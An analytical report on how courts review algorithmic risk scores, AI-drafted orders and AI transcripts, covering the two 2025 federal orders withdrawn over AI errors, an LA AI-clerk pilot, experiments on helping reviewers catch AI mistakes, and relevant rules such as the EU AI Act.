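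*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes the worksheets that a probation officer or prosecutor fills in after a conviction. The cover page shows the range of sentences that the state's guidelines recommend. Below the range is a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which the official ticks if the risk score is low enough. A judge who wants to see the score itself has to look through the pages behind the cover.

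Judges must explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. But a tick in the box only adds alternatives to the sentences the guidelines already allow, so a judge can ignore it and impose the usual jail term without giving a reason. *Judging Risk*, another study of Virginia, notes that states have made such instruments advisory, which leaves judges much discretion.

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the tick mattered by comparing offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off, who were nearly identical except that one group had a tick. Those with a tick were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Still, fewer than half of all the offenders with a tick avoided the usual jail or prison sentence.

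The score did not achieve the state's aim. Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high scores, so the overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders stayed the same. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the score less over time. The published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) again found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

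Judges' treatment of young people explains part of this. Young offenders are more likely to reoffend, so they get higher scores, but judges have traditionally considered them less to blame. After Virginia adopted the score, the chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

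This leniency could count as thousands of bad overrides if the courts should lock up only those most likely to reoffend, or as good oversight if a 19-year-old deserves another chance. On the second view, the judges considered something that the score was never meant to measure.

But judges also used this discretion in a way that is harder to defend: they were more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in racial disparities statewide, but they did find one in the courts where the score had the most influence.

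Prosecutors also influenced many of the sentences, so these decisions were not always the judge's own. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors could see the score during plea negotiations.

### Why an override rate is not enough

A court could try to monitor its judges by counting how often each one overrides a decision tool. Suppose the tool makes the right recommendation in 80 of 100 cases, and two judges each override it 20 times.

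| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 5 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Correct decisions | 90 | 68 |

Judge A and Judge B each override the tool in 20 of 100 cases, but Judge A reduces the number of errors from 20 to 10, while Judge B raises it to 32. Overriding 20 cases at random would also produce 32 errors on average. A third judge who approved every recommendation without reading it would have an override rate of zero and make 20 errors, 12 fewer than Judge B.

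When there are only two possible decisions, each override either corrects an error or creates one. If the tool is right in a share *a* of cases, the judge overrides it in a share *o*, and a share *h* of those overrides are right, the share of correct decisions is

*a* + *o*(2*h* − 1)

Overriding helps only when *h* is more than one half. Three-quarters of Judge A's overrides are right, compared with a fifth of Judge B's.

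Agreement with a tool is just as ambiguous. If a judge accepts 80 recommendations and five are wrong, the record doesn't show whether the judge studied those five files and reached the wrong conclusion or never opened them. If the tool were right 99 times out of 100, a diligent judge and a careless one might both accept nearly every recommendation.

Real judges also differ in how well they override algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm's recommendations while others did worse. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who were charged with violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail defendants with an address in another state, although having such an address did little to predict misconduct. The finding is tentative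 because the study covered so few judges, but it suggests that good overrides depend on knowing which extra facts matter.

Measuring *h* requires a way to tell whether the judge or the tool was right. Ben-Michael and colleagues needed a randomised trial just to estimate how the number of mistakes changed, and they still had to define a mistake by what the arrestee did next. In Virginia, that definition would count leniency towards a young person as an error whenever that person reoffended.

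Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far doesn't suggest that judges rely too much on risk scores. Judges override the scores often, which rules out the idea that they approve everything, and the fading influence of Virginia's score is further evidence against it. But overrides in some cases don't show that the judge examined the others. The conclusion also covers only a few scores, mostly in the United States, and may not extend to software that writes the judge's order.

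Disagreeing with an AI-drafted order can take more work than disagreeing with a risk score, because the judge may have to rewrite the order instead of only choosing another bond or sentence. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers objected to fewer AI values when they had to type a correction, and rewriting a legal argument takes far more effort than typing a value. A draft also includes reasons and citations, and each citation is another thing for the judge to check.

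### Two orders that skipped review

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders that contained errors after their staff used generative AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists misquoted state law, references to people who did not appear in the case and invented quotations attributed to defendants. The committee's chairman, Senator Chuck Grassley, asked both judges what had happened and released their replies in October.

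In New Jersey, a law school intern used ChatGPT for legal research on an opinion in a securities case. Judge Julien Neals (2025) wrote that this broke his chambers' policy, which he had previously given to staff only verbally. In Mississippi, a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary restraining order. Judge Henry Wingate (2025) wrote that the clerk used it to synthesise public information from the case.

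Both judges said that their drafts normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but that someone had put an early draft on the docket before this review. Wingate called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight". Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that both have since changed how they review rulings.

The lawyers in each case pointed out the errors. Defence counsel wrote to Neals on 22 July, 22 days after he issued the opinion. In Mississippi, the defendants filed a motion, and the court replaced the order three days after issuing it. Lawyers have reason to closely read an order against their client, but a litigant without a lawyer might not notice an invented quotation.

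These cases give little evidence of how many AI errors a judge catches because, according to the judges, nobody completed the review. They do show that a court needs to know how often a review happens as well as how well it works. Suppose a review catches 95 per cent of serious errors, but one draft in ten skips the review. The court then catches 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent, of the errors. It misses almost three times as many as it would if staff reviewed every draft.

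The letters are also the judges' own accounts, written for a senator who was investigating them. Neither judge explains who put the draft on the docket or whether he had read it himself. Wingate mentions that he manages "a very busy docket" but doesn't blame the mistake on it. Saying that overwork caused either error would be a guess.

Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it, and staff must attach a printout of each cited case. The printouts should expose invented cases, which staff would be unable to print, and they make quotations easier to check. They may also help with the original problem, because a draft without them has visibly not been through the process. Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing and strengthened his review procedure.

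Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) quotes judges and law professors who think courts have more to gain from embracing the technology than from banning it. On 31 July, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) issued interim guidance to all federal courts that allows staff to use and experiment with AI. The office recommends that they independently verify everything the AI produces and warns them against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. A busy chambers would have to find time for that verification.

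### An AI clerk for California judges

Some courts are testing software built to do part of a law clerk's job. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles County Superior Court began a pilot in February 2026 with a tool from the company Learned Hand, under a contract worth about $314,000. The tool combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six judges and their research attorneys use it mainly to do legal research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings in civil cases.

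The court said it was testing the tool only on motions that judges had already decided and was months, if not years, from putting it into use. In June, the Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026) reported that Judge Lawrence Riff, who supervises the court's civil division, said fears that judges use generative AI to draft orders were misplaced. His statement is compatible with the pilot if the drafts are only tests. However, the contract also allows tests on live cases and a later expansion to criminal, family and probate matters.

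Other California courts already use more general products. Of the 51 courts that had answered CalMatters' records requests, about a dozen said they used AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. In Los Angeles and Riverside counties, court policy requires disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document, so a litigant may never learn that a judge started from an AI draft and edited it.

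One Los Angeles judge had heard colleagues suggest that the tool could one day write tentative decisions on claims of racial bias in convictions, and feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". The court says it has no plans to use the tool this way, though the contract permits it. The judge's fear is plausible, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite several experiments in which a starting figure influenced judges' later decisions, but those experiments did not involve AI drafts.

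Tests on old motions can show whether the tool finds the right cases and how often its draft agrees with the earlier ruling, but agreement with a past judge doesn't prove that either was right. More importantly, a judge in such a test already has an independent ruling to compare with the draft. In a live case, the judge would read the draft before deciding and might not notice an argument that the tool had left out. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias but had published no results by May 2026.

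Workload is the company's main argument for the tool. Its founder, Shlomo Klapper, told CalMatters that hiring could not keep up with growing caseloads and that every judge and staff attorney should have an AI clerk. Riverside County, which has a $10,000 agreement to test the tool, has so far given it to seven attorneys, mostly for research memos. When Klapper asked which tasks caused the most trouble, the court suggested that in criminal cases he focus on "things with the largest paper records", such as challenges to death sentences. A good summary would save the most time in those cases, but they would also require the most reading from a judge who wanted to be sure nothing was left out.

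## Trials of ways to help reviewers catch errors

A court whose reviewers miss too many errors can give them less to do, for example through breaks, relief staff or shorter lists of cases. It can also try to make them check harder, using measures such as warnings, planted errors and rules about when they may see the AI's answer. Research on divided attention suggests that reducing the workload will help more, because a clerk hunting for an exhibit has little attention left for the transcript, however conscientious she is. But most of the trials gave participants a single quiet task, which suits measures that make people check harder.

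### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

The easiest remedy is to tell reviewers that the AI can be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants imagined they were doctors and used a simple rule to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. For half of them, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong about ten, always the ones with one particular mix of cells. Participants had no other task and could see the sample and the suggestion together.

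In the first experiment, students who read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13 per cent of the samples on which the AI gave bad advice. The figure was 20 per cent for students who read the equivalent statement that 80 per cent were correct, and 29 per cent for those who read nothing about accuracy. The difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. The "20 per cent wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the samples.

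The uninformed students later estimated the AI's error rate at 22 per cent, which was closer to the true 17 per cent than the other groups' estimates. Yet they followed its bad advice more often than any other group. So people can estimate fairly accurately how often a system fails without using that estimate to decide when to distrust it.

In the second experiment, some people read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible". They were wrong on about 17 per cent of the samples where the AI's advice was bad, compared with about 30 per cent for people who didn't read it. When Vicente and Matute repeated the comparison in a third experiment, the figures were 32 and 35 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Pooling the two experiments gives about 24 per cent with the warning and 32 per cent without it, so the warning probably helps a little.

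In the third experiment, people who worked without the AI misclassified only 4 per cent of the same samples. The AI's advice therefore caused most of the other participants' mistakes, and the warning prevented few of them.

A warning takes seconds to read, and in the first experiment it did not make people reject good advice more often. A court loses almost nothing by giving one, but it shouldn't count the warning as a safeguard. More elaborate instructions may not work better. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* describes an experiment without AI in which 293 people assessed the evidence in a police investigation. Some were told to try to disprove their beliefs, but this did not make them more accurate about an innocent suspect. One explanation in the paper is that brief, demanding instructions add to people's mental load and lead them to rely on intuition.

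### Judging before seeing the answer

A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this idea and two related ones in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

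Buçinca and colleagues tested three "cognitive forcing functions," designs meant to interrupt the habit of accepting whatever appears on the screen. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer, some had to click a button to see the suggestion, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The analysis covered 199 people, who had no other tasks to do at the same time.

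| Share who picked the right ingredient to remove | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI got wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| All questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But people who never saw the AI's suggestions did much better on the same questions, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from the wrong suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the trial gives no particular reason to prefer answering first over a simple delay.

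The forcing designs did not change overall accuracy, because participants did better on questions the AI got wrong but worse on those it got right. Judging from the averages, accuracy on questions the AI got right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent, which is equivalent to more false alarms. This trade-off may be worthwhile where a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary correction. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, though not more mentally demanding.

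Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric assessments of violence risk. The designs failed particularly with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Similarly, people who enjoy such thinking benefited most in the meal experiment, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM.

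Doctors have tried to teach the same habit instead of building it into software. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals who had learned about common reasoning errors made fewer diagnostic mistakes in written cases. Sherbino found no such benefit among medical students trained in cognitive forcing.

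None of these results comes from people who were doing a second job at the same time, and the remedy could backfire for people who are. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cautions that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance. Answering first also requires the reviewer to do the whole task herself. A judge who reaches a decision before opening the AI's draft gets an independent check on her reasoning, but she doesn't save time on the decision.

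### Marking doubtful words

Many speech-recognition programs give each word a confidence score between 0 and 1. An editing tool can underline the words that score below a threshold to show the reviewer where to look. If the marks were accurate, the reviewer could find more errors while reading less carefully.

In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) first checked how accurate the marks are. They ran 90 English recordings through nine speech recognition programs and chose the best threshold for each transcript, which a court could not do without already knowing the errors. Even so, the marks missed between 36 and 64 per cent of the errors, depending on the program, and 45 to 59 per cent of the marked words had been transcribed correctly.

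These figures exclude words that the program omitted. An omitted word, such as "not", isn't in the transcript, so it has no confidence score and the software can't underline it. The nine programs omitted 7,489 words, which by a rough calculation is nearly a fifth of all their errors.

The researchers then had 36 people correct transcripts of three-minute German recordings as the audio played, with no chance to replay it. About 6 per cent of the words in the transcripts were wrong. Each person worked once without marks, once with about 4 per cent of words underlined and once with 13 to 21 per cent underlined. Their corrections reduced the word error rate by 47, 48 and 45 per cent respectively, so the marks made no measurable difference.

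The marks do seem to have affected which errors people corrected. With the moderate number of marks, the odds that a person changed an error were 2.6 times as high if the software had underlined it. If the software underlined half of the errors and people corrected 48 per cent overall, they would have corrected about 60 per cent of the underlined errors and 36 per cent of the others. If they would have corrected both kinds equally often without marks, the marks led them to correct more of the underlined errors and fewer of the others. However, words that the software rates as doubtful may also look odd to people, in which case people would have corrected more of those errors than of the others even without marks.

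The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues gives firmer evidence that marking some errors can make people miss the unmarked ones. Alerts that failed to flag a dangerous drug made students far more likely to miss it, and many seem to have assumed that no warning meant the drug was safe.

A numerical confidence rating may not help either. In the meal experiment, some of the people who saw the AI's suggestion from the start also saw its confidence rating whenever that rating was low. They did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation.

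Live correction requires people to listen, read and type at once, so the German participants were busier than those in the other laboratory trials. But they had no second job to make a shortcut more valuable. A clerk who can spare only ten seconds a minute for the transcript might catch more errors by checking only the underlined words than by checking at random, though she would miss almost every error the system made with high confidence.

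### Planting errors

Airports have long used threat image projection to keep screeners alert to rare targets. The system adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then immediately tells the screener whether she caught it. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), many countries require the system, and airports also use the results to identify screeners who detect too few threats.

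The planted images are meant to counter the prevalence effect. The model of a reviewer's threshold from the earlier section on rare failures gives a rough idea of the benefits and drawbacks. Suppose a reviewer reads 600 lines an hour, six of which contain a real error, and the court plants errors in 24 of the others. The share of lines with an error rises from 1 to 5 per cent. If the reviewer considers a miss as bad as a false alarm and responds ideally to the new rate, her detection rate rises from 10 to 32 per cent.

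| In one hour | No planted errors | 24 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors caught, out of 6 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Planted errors caught | 0 | 7.7 |
| False alarms | 0.3 | 3.8 |

She would catch about one more real error an hour, but would also have three or four more false alarms and about eight interruptions to deal with planted errors. A reviewer with spare time can handle this, but it adds to a busy reviewer's workload. The gain also depends on her treating the planted errors as real. If they look different from real errors, she may learn to look for the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some projected images look unrealistic, for example because they contain visible artefacts, which could make the system less effective.

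Planted errors have proved useful for measuring performance. A screener's record on about 100 projected images is a reasonably reliable measure if the images are hard enough. It also predicted how well screeners did in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past 474 screeners. At a detection rate of 60 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way with 100 planted errors and about 30 with ten.

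The covert tests show that screeners who are good at finding fake weapons are also good at finding real ones, but they don't show that screeners would have done worse without the fakes. Maguire and Dunn wrote the American aviation regulator a plan for testing whether the projected images improve and maintain detection. To find out, an airport would have to withhold the images from some screeners at random and give everyone covert tests. The images' long use can't replace that comparison, because regulations can keep a practice going whether or not it works.

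### Breaks and rotation

Breaks are meant to restore attention after a long watch, and rotation gives the watch to someone fresh. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on airport screening research, describes a study in which screeners' hit rate fell by 2 per cent after ten minutes when the workload was high, then fell faster as the shift went on. It adds that breaks generally make people faster and more accurate in tasks that require attention.

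The screening study measured the decline but did not test the effect of a break. Most of the direct evidence that rest restores detection still comes from Mackworth, whose volunteers only had to watch a clock.

The benefit of breaks is easy to overestimate because they can only undo a decline in a reviewer's detection rate. They don't help her catch errors she would have missed in the first minute. If her rate falls steadily from 70 to 50 per cent during a session, it averages 60 per cent. Breaks that kept her completely fresh would raise the average to 70 per cent, and she would still miss three errors in ten.

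In after-the-fact review, ten minutes of rest in every hour makes the job take a fifth longer. In live review, somebody else has to take over during the break and may not know the names and events that came up earlier. Interpreters avoid this by having both partners stay for the whole hearing, which doubles the staff time. A clerk who switches from the transcript to exhibits for ten minutes isn't resting as Mackworth's participants did, and nobody has shown that switching tasks would refresh her.

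### A second reader

A second reviewer may notice what the first missed. Radiology provides the best evidence because many European breast cancer programmes have two radiologists read every scan. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* notes that this improves detection but doubles the workload.

*Breast cancer screening with digital breast tomosynthesis* compares several ways of reading 14,772 scans from women of whom 157 had cancer.

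| | One reader | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 14,772 | 29,544 |
| Cancers found | 115 | 127 |
| Cancers missed | 42 | 30 |
| Healthy women called back | 315 | 404 |

The second reading found 12 more cancers, about one for every 1,200 extra readings. For each additional cancer found, the programme called back about seven more healthy women.

The gain would have been much larger if the two readers had missed cancers independently. One reader found 73 per cent of the cancers, and two readers who each missed 27 per cent independently would both miss only 7 per cent, or about 11 cancers. The two together missed 30. Some tumours are probably hard or impossible for anyone to see on the scan, and radiologists may also discuss a suspicious scan and wrongly decide that it is harmless. Similarly, two people who listen to the same mumbled answer are likely to have trouble with the same word.

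Whether a second reader of mammograms increases false alarms depends on how the screening programme settles disagreements. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* says that double reading can produce more false positives, while *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* says that it leads to fewer recalls. Both can be true. If one reader's suspicion is enough to call a woman back, each reader's false alarms add to the total. If the readers have to agree or a third person decides, the second reader can also prevent recalls based on the first reader's mistaken suspicions.

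The multi-vendor study simulated replacing one of the two radiologists with AI in 275,900 past cases. Detection was at least about as good, but the share of cases that needed arbitration, in which people settle a disagreement between readers, rose from 3.3 to 12.3 per cent. Even so, human workload fell by 45 per cent assuming arbitration takes as long as one reading, and by 30 per cent assuming it takes four times as long.

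Extra reviewers help less when they interfere with each other's edits. In the captioning experiment described earlier, groups of three who shared a document removed only a third of the errors, and many people complained of conflicting edits. The 36 people in the later study of confidence marks each worked alone and removed nearly half. Their recordings were shorter and their transcripts started with fewer errors, so the comparison is rough, but it does not support the idea that three people correcting a text together do better than one.

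### Sending fewer cases to people

A programme can also reduce reviewers' work by having them check only some cases, or check some cases less thoroughly. In the largest trial, in Sweden, Lång and colleagues randomly assigned 80,033 women to either standard double reading or AI-supported reading, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of scans in the AI group were each read by only one radiologist.

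The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. They found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the other group. In each group, 1.5 per cent of women had a false alarm. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two detection rates is 1.0 to 1.5. This is strong evidence that the lighter workload did not reduce detection, and weaker evidence that the radiologists found more cancers in the AI group.

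The radiologists did better with less work, but they also had the AI's support when they read a scan, so the trial can't separate the effect of less work from the effect of better information. Lång's team used the AI's estimate of cancer risk to decide which scans needed two readers, not how busy the radiologists were.

Sorting cases this way has the same weakness as marking doubtful words, because people look less carefully at cases where the AI is confidently wrong. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a study by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues in which skipping the lowest-risk scans would have saved 17 per cent of the work but excluded 1 per cent of the scans that showed cancer. In a study by Balta and colleagues, one radiologist instead of two still read the low-risk scans. This saved more work, 33 per cent, and missed none of the cancers that screening had detected.

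The evidence covered here includes no trial of routing by the reviewer's own workload. The submarine design by Conklin and colleagues sends a busy crew fewer low-value alerts. It also estimates how exposed the vessel is to a cyberattack, and interrupts more readily when communications links are open and an attack is more likely. Depending on the risk and the time available, the system may handle an alert itself, show the operator the most doubtful step in the AI's reasoning, request a full check or refer the case to specialists on shore.

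Earlier systems measured workload through brain activity, heart rate or mistakes on the task. Conklin and colleagues want to avoid putting sensors on the operator, so they rely on rules such as treating more than 15 nearby vessels as a sign of high load. They acknowledge that these rules still need to be calibrated against how well people review alerts.

The remedy could also create the problem it is meant to solve: an operator who sees fewer cases because the AI handles the rest may start to approve whatever remains. The design therefore logs every alert that the AI handled alone and occasionally sends the operator one to check, which puts back some of the work the system removed.

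Selective checking could also suit people with a single task but too little time. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave specialists in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops collected participants' opinions and did not compare how many errors each approach caught.

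### Less work or more effort

The trials differ in what they changed, but none of the main ones gave reviewers a separate second task.

| Remedy | What it changes | Conditions | Effect on missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Effort | One quiet task | Fell from 30% to 17%, then no clear effect when repeated |
| Forcing designs | Effort | One quiet task | Fell from 92% to 73% |
| Marks on doubtful words | Where people look | Live correction only | No measurable effect |
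| Planted images | Effort and expectations | Airport screening | No controlled comparison |
| Breaks | Time on watch | One quiet task | Rest restored detection |
| Second radiologist | Number of readers | Reading scans | Fell from 27% to 19% |
| One radiologist for low-risk scans | Amount of reading | Reading scans | No sign of a rise |

Several results together support reducing reviewers' workload. In the 1993 automation experiments, people missed many of a program's failures when they had other tasks but few when they had none. In the Swedish trial, radiologists with AI support read far fewer scans and found at least as many cancers. Remedies that require more effort from reviewers left many errors in place even though participants had nothing else to do. Busy reviewers have less effort to give, so there is little reason to expect these remedies to work better in a courtroom.

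Several findings count against that view. Warnings worked in two of the three experiments, and forcing helped more than many workload measures could. The medical students missed many dangerous drugs even when nobody interrupted them, so relieving a reviewer of other duties doesn't guarantee that she will use the time to check. Adding a second radiologist improved detection even though it increased the total work.

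In the automation experiments, people whose program kept changing in reliability caught far more of its failures than the others did. Their workload was no lighter, but the changes gave them a reason to keep looking. This is the clearest sign that a reviewer's attention can improve under concurrent load, although a court would be unlikely to want to make its software unreliable to get this effect.

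On balance, the evidence favours reducing reviewers' competing work first, mainly because they have been shown to catch errors only when they had less of it. That doesn't justify abandoning attempts to make reviewers try harder, since a reviewer who has time to check still needs a reason to do it. A warning, or a rule that she must decide before seeing the AI's answer, could give her one.

To compare the two approaches properly, researchers would need four groups: busy reviewers and undisturbed reviewers, each with and without a remedy such as a warning. If the warning raised detection by ten percentage points among undisturbed reviewers and not at all among busy ones, that would be strong evidence that extra effort can't make up for a lack of time. Detecting such a difference with the usual 80 per cent power would take about 770 seeded errors in each group. The total would be four times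 the number needed to compare only busy and undisturbed reviewers.

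## Designing the review of transcripts and draft decisions

Courts can't wait for that experiment, because court reporters and judges already sign documents that software helped to write. Signing makes them responsible for the text, but the rules on signing include little about how to check it.

### What the rules require

In Indiana, where the appeal judges complained about the transcript in *Williams*, the courts' *Rule 28. Preparation Of Transcript By Court Reporter* requires the reporter to certify that the transcript "is correct". The version in force since July 2026 explains how to sign and file the transcript, but it doesn't require the reporter to listen to the recording, and it sets no maximum error rate.

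A 2020 version of Indiana Courts' *Rule 11. Duties Of Court Reporter* gives the reporter 45 days from the notice of appeal to file the transcript and allows outside services to do all the transcription. A reporter may therefore certify a transcript that someone else typed. In a pilot with 20 appeals, the Indiana Court of Appeals (2012) let outside firms certify the transcripts.

The British government has promised human review of AI court transcripts but has not yet designed the process. In January 2026 the justice minister Sarah Sackman told Parliament that before the courts service expands AI transcription, it would need "appropriate human manual review processes" and a decision on whether AI transcripts count as evidence in the same way as others (Sackman (2026), in *Criminal Proceedings*). According to Solicitor News' *AI-Generated Transcripts Piloted in Criminal Proceedings as Government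 Acknowledges Error Risks*, she also promised ways to identify, challenge and correct errors, but gave no details.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Providers must also enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias. The article requires two people to confirm a result only when a system identifies someone biometrically.

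These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that summer delayed them until 2 December 2027 for systems used in the administration of justice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their provider substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)).

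Even then, Article 14 probably won't cover a clerk who checks a transcript. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Its examples for courts class software that drafts judgments as high-risk, but not software that only transcribes hearings. The Commission accepts that wrong transcripts may affect people's fundamental rights, but it leaves transcription out because it doesn't help a judge to interpret facts or law. Software that also summarised the main arguments could be classed as high-risk. The draft is not binding, as DLA Piper (2026) notes, and the final version is due by August 2027.

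For draft judgments, the AI Act puts the duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias on the wrong party. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this duty falls on the provider, while the reviewer's employer controls many of the causes of the bias, such as workload. The employer must give reviewers the necessary training, authority and support, but the Act doesn't define how much support is necessary. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will only issue a notice, and the trials showed that general warnings prevent few errors.

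Proving a breach would also be hard, because one wrong decision doesn't show that a reviewer deferred to the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier add that only another legal procedure can test whether a judicial decision was right.

A court could comply with any of these rules and still give a clerk ten minutes to check a day of testimony, because none of them sets a minimum review time, the number of staff or the share of errors that reviewers must catch.

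### When a review requirement does harm

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such requirements can make matters worse. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and other documents he examined, 20 restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress the official's discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

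Green first reviews experiments and field studies and concludes that people can't reliably do what oversight policies expect of them, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. He then argues that the promise of oversight makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

Green gives the example of *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing. The court was worried about the score's accuracy, so it required a list of warnings and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless unless it can change a sentence, in which case it needs to be good enough on its own merits.

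When Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the reviewers for "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. A court that bought poor transcription software, expecting a clerk to fix the text, could likewise blame the clerk for any errors that remained.

One argument for keeping a human reviewer is that decisions would be worse without one. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system in Michigan decided many unemployment fraud cases without staff. The state later found that 93 per cent of the automated findings it reviewed were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) counts about 28,000 further cases in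 which staff had some involvement. Government Technology describes the error rate in those cases as lower but still significant. By the end of its review, the state had reversed about 44,000 of more than 62,000 findings (WKAR, 2017).

Staff and the computer may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much staff involvement helped. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) provides better evidence. It found that staff at a child abuse hotline were less likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation when the software had displayed a wrong score, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation.

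Green would also keep reviewers. Most policies assume that review works, but he would require an agency to show that it does before adopting a tool. The agency would test the review with ordinary volunteers and then with its own staff, publish the results, and get approval from the public or an elected body. It would keep monitoring the reviewers after adopting the tool.

His objection is stronger for draft decisions than for transcripts. Most of his evidence concerns predictions, where reviewers can't look up the right answer. Reviewers can check a transcript against its recording, as the medical transcriptionists did to good effect. His proposal suits transcripts well for the same reason. Before signing a contract, a court can plant errors in an old transcript, give it to the clerks who would do the job, and count how many they find.

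### A day of testimony in numbers

Six hours of testimony at 160 words a minute comes to 57,600 words. If the transcription software's word error rate is 2 per cent, the draft has 1,152 errors. A reader who finds 80 per cent of them leaves about 230 in the transcript.

If the first reader of a transcript misses 230 errors, a second reader who finds 80 per cent of them leaves 46. But the errors that the first reader missed are probably harder to find than average, as seems to have been the case with mammograms. If the second reader finds only half of them, 115 remain.

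The table also shows how much time the review takes, on the assumption that each reader listens to the whole recording at normal speed, spends another 10 seconds on each correction and never changes a correct word to a wrong one.

| | Errors found | Errors left | Hours of work | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader, finding 80% | 922 | 230 | 8.6 | 108 |
| Second reader, finding 80% of the rest | 184 | 46 | 6.5 | 28 |
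| Second reader, finding half of the rest | 115 | 115 | 6.3 | 18 |

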